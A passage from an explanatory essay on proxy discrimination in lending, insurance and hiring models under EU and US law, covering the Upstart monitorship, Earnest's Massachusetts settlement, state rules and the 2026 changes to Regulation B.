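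European insurers have clearer guidance on a similar question. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums. The European Commission then published guidelines under which insurers could still collect data on sex for some internal purposes, such as monitoring the mix of risks they cover. They could also keep using a factor correlated with sex if it was a true risk factor in its own right. In car insurance, for example, they could use engine size but not the driver's height or weight. Averaging has much the same effect, since a feature keeps only the weight justified by how well it predicts risk among people of the same sex.

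All these methods need data on which groups people belong to. American rules generally stop lenders from asking about race, although mortgage lenders have to record it for monitoring. Congress amended ECOA in 1996 to encourage lenders to test themselves for discrimination. Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm in its 2026 rule that lenders could still estimate applicants' demographics to check their compliance. The CFPB declined, saying this guidance was too detailed for a regulation, so the rule neither endorses nor prohibits the practice.

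EU law normally gives special protection to data on ethnicity, religion and health, but Article 10(5) of the 2024 AI Act lets the provider of a high-risk system process them where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include most of those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

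Those conditions suit a correction made during training but fit poorly with group cut-offs, which require knowing every new applicant's group for as long as the model is in use. The article does not change the rules for using data on sex or age, which do not have special protection under EU data law. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission to companies that deploy high-risk systems and, in some cases, to other AI systems.

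### Removing a proxy and searching for alternatives

Removing an input carries less legal risk, because the lender then treats nobody according to their group. Few lenders would want to delete every input that correlates with race, though, so the practical question is how much accuracy they must give up. Fagan proposes that when two models predict equally well, the lender should use the one whose inputs have less total power to stand in for the protected attribute. If reducing that power would lower accuracy, he leaves the decision mostly to lawmakers, who could gradually set caps on that power.

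In Fagan's example, a bank is not allowed to consider marital status but finds that default is related to a change of surname and the number of joint accounts. Once a statistician adds marital status to the model, these two inputs no longer help explain default. Before 2026, their lawfulness under the effects test would have depended on whether the bank could find another input that predicted default equally well and had less to do with marriage.

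The lending example is harder, because averaging out the proxy effect cut expected repayments from 67.6 to 64 per 100 loans. Fagan's rule for equally accurate models would let the bank keep using the address. Under the old commentary to Regulation B, the result would have depended on whether 64 repayments met the bank's need reasonably "as well" as 67.6.

### Upstart's lending model

An unusual attempt to settle such matters by agreement ended over the same question. Upstart, the lender where Sharma works, used education and other unconventional data to assess borrowers. After civil rights and borrowers' groups raised concerns, it agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its fair-lending practices from 2020 to 2024.

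The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021) reported that the monitor, Relman Colfax, found no single variable that appeared to act as a proxy for race or national origin, but noted the limits of testing whether combinations of variables did. The monitor also found that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white applicants. It had not adjusted this comparison for creditworthiness and did not treat the disparity alone as a violation. Under its method, the parties had to respond to the disparity by looking for a less discriminatory model.

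By 2022, Relman Colfax had identified an alternative model that would probably have been viable, but Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was finished. The monitor then recommended applying the method to the new version. The final report, in March 2024, again found no close proxies or pricing disparities, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report on AI* (2024). Disparities in approvals remained. Upstart adopted nearly all the monitor's recommendations but rejected the alternative model, saying it would reduce accuracy too much. Upstart proposed its own alternative, which it said could substantially reduce the disparities, but the monitor did not validate those claims, and the parties reached an impasse.

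They disagreed about what counts as equal performance. Relman Colfax wanted to allow for uncertainty about how well any model will perform. Its final report warned against rejecting every alternative that fails to match the existing model exactly on a chosen measure, according to American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* (2024).

The monitor has a point, since two estimates will almost never match exactly. But an allowance for uncertainty depends on how much data the lender has. In the lending example, chance typically moves the number of repayments from 100 loans by about 4 in either direction, so the bank could not reliably detect a loss of 3.6. With 10,000 loans, the expected loss would be 360 and the typical variation only about 43. The same alternative would therefore pass at a small bank and fail at a large one. A lender and its regulator would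 do better to agree in advance on how large a loss is acceptable.

The case shows that a search for proxies can leave a dispute about approvals unresolved. The monitor cleared the individual variables, but the argument continued for more than two years. CFPB's *Fair Lending Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* describes examiners checking whether lenders had looked for less discriminatory alternatives to their models. Now that the effects test is gone, Regulation B no longer gives lenders a reason to look for those alternatives.

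### Earnest's school default rates

In 2025, Massachusetts obtained a correction from the student lender Earnest over its use of the cohort default rate, the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. Earnest used this rate in its scoring of student loan refinancing applications until September 2017. According to the state Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the variable made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalized in both approvals and loan terms.

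The office also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. Staff had chosen the refinancing model's variables and weights by judgement, without firm procedures for checking that they predicted default. Earnest then built a second model, for new student loans, at least partly to reproduce the first model's decisions. If so, the second model learned from earlier decisions instead of repayments, which can directly cause label bias. Rejected applicants might not have discovered any of this, because the list of refusal reasons that staff chose from did not always include the educational variables.

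Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no violation. It agreed to pay $2.5 million and to test its underwriting models for fair lending every year and after events such as a model update. It must also keep records of each model's data, parameters and test results. According to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Earnest will also stop using the cohort default rate and a rule that automatically rejected applicants without at least a green card.

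The allegations describe a disparity but don't establish proxy dependence. A college's default rate might still predict repayment among borrowers of the same race, for example if some colleges prepare students badly for work. Other inputs can also partly replace a deleted variable as a proxy, so the annual tests may matter more than the deletion.

No court ruled on the case. The office had argued that using the variable violated ECOA, and that argument is harder to make now that Regulation B has changed. But the office also relied on the state's own ban on unfair and deceptive practices, which the CFPB cannot amend.

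### State rules

Several states regulate proxies and automated decisions directly. Colorado's 2021 insurance law, under which the regulator drafted its coefficient test, covers outside consumer data and the algorithms that use them. Under this law, an insurer discriminates unfairly if such data correlate with a protected attribute and produce a disproportionately negative outcome for a group, beyond what the data's relation to insurance losses and costs can reasonably explain. This standard is closer to a ban on proxy dependence than the ordinary disparate-impact test is. In 2024, Colorado passed a broader law on AI in important decisions, but it postponed that law the following year.

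New York's financial regulator told insurers in July 2024 to check whether outside data or AI systems have a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If they do, the insurer should establish that it has a legitimate, lawful and fair reason for the practice, and then search for a less discriminatory variable or method. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit every year and publish selection rates for each group. The city doesn't limit the gap between those rates, so an employer can report a large gap and still comply.

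Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups in AI systems for decisions such as hiring. By early September 2026, California's legislature had passed a bill to let the state step up its own enforcement against discrimination in lending and housing, as Place reported in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (2026).

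A national lender may therefore have to look for less discriminatory alternatives in some states even though federal regulators no longer ask for them. The CFPB acknowledged that other laws still impose disparate-impact liability but said it had neither the authority nor the expertise to advise lenders on them.

### Proxies chosen to reach parity

The legal risk increases when a developer deliberately uses proxies to bring groups closer together. In *Students for Fair Admissions* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina, and warned universities that what "cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". Applying this principle, Fagan says a college that wants to admit fewer East Asian students would break the law if it deliberately marked down a combination of test scores and volunteer work because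 that combination was common among them.

The federal government has extended the argument to measures that help disadvantaged groups. Hellman quotes a July 2025 memorandum in which Attorney General Pam Bondi told recipients of federal funds that neutral criteria acting as proxies are illegal if they are meant to advantage or disadvantage people by protected characteristics. Her examples included geographic targeting. The CFPB added almost the same test to the commentary on Regulation B in 2026.

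Parity-constrained training is vulnerable to this argument. In the lending example, it made the bank's model count a favoured address against applicants only because such addresses were more common in group 1. The bank could reply that it never chose the address as a criterion, but it did choose a constraint meant to raise approvals in group 0.

A test of intention treats the two kinds of proxy use very differently. The new commentary would not prohibit the bank's original model, because nobody designed it to favour group 1. A developer who tries to offset the advantage to group 1 has acted with the groups in mind, and so faces more legal risk than one who never checked whether the model favoured a group.

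The CFPB takes the constitutional concern further, arguing that the threat of disparate-impact claims can push lenders to balance their results by race and so treat similar people differently. On a broad reading, this argument makes even a search for less discriminatory models suspect, because the lender looks at the groups' results before choosing a model.

Opponents reply that *Students for Fair Admissions* concerned universities that considered each applicant's race, and that it did not address disparate impact. The ruling still let applicants describe how race had affected their lives. Fagan thinks universities could lawfully recruit using neutral factors that correlate with race, such as family income, before the decision and still can. The harder case is a university that prefers applicants who are the first in their family to attend college, partly because it expects this to increase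 racial diversity. Hellman points out that whether this preference is a proxy for race depends on which account of proxies one accepts.

Courts have so far been more permissive than the federal agencies. In May 2023, a month before the Supreme Court's ruling, a federal appeals court upheld a race-neutral admissions policy at Thomas Jefferson High School in Virginia, although critics said it was meant to change the school's racial balance. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, which left the decision standing but set no national precedent.

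Some commenters also told the CFPB that credit, unlike university admission, is not a competition for a fixed number of places. That is true of a lender that can fund everyone who meets its standard, but some applicants can still lose their loans because of a correction. When the bank switched to the averaged score, 44 applicants lost theirs because they no longer had an advantage that their address should never have given them. Under the parity constraint, applicants from the same neighbourhood can lose a loan because their address now counts against them, which is much harder to defend.
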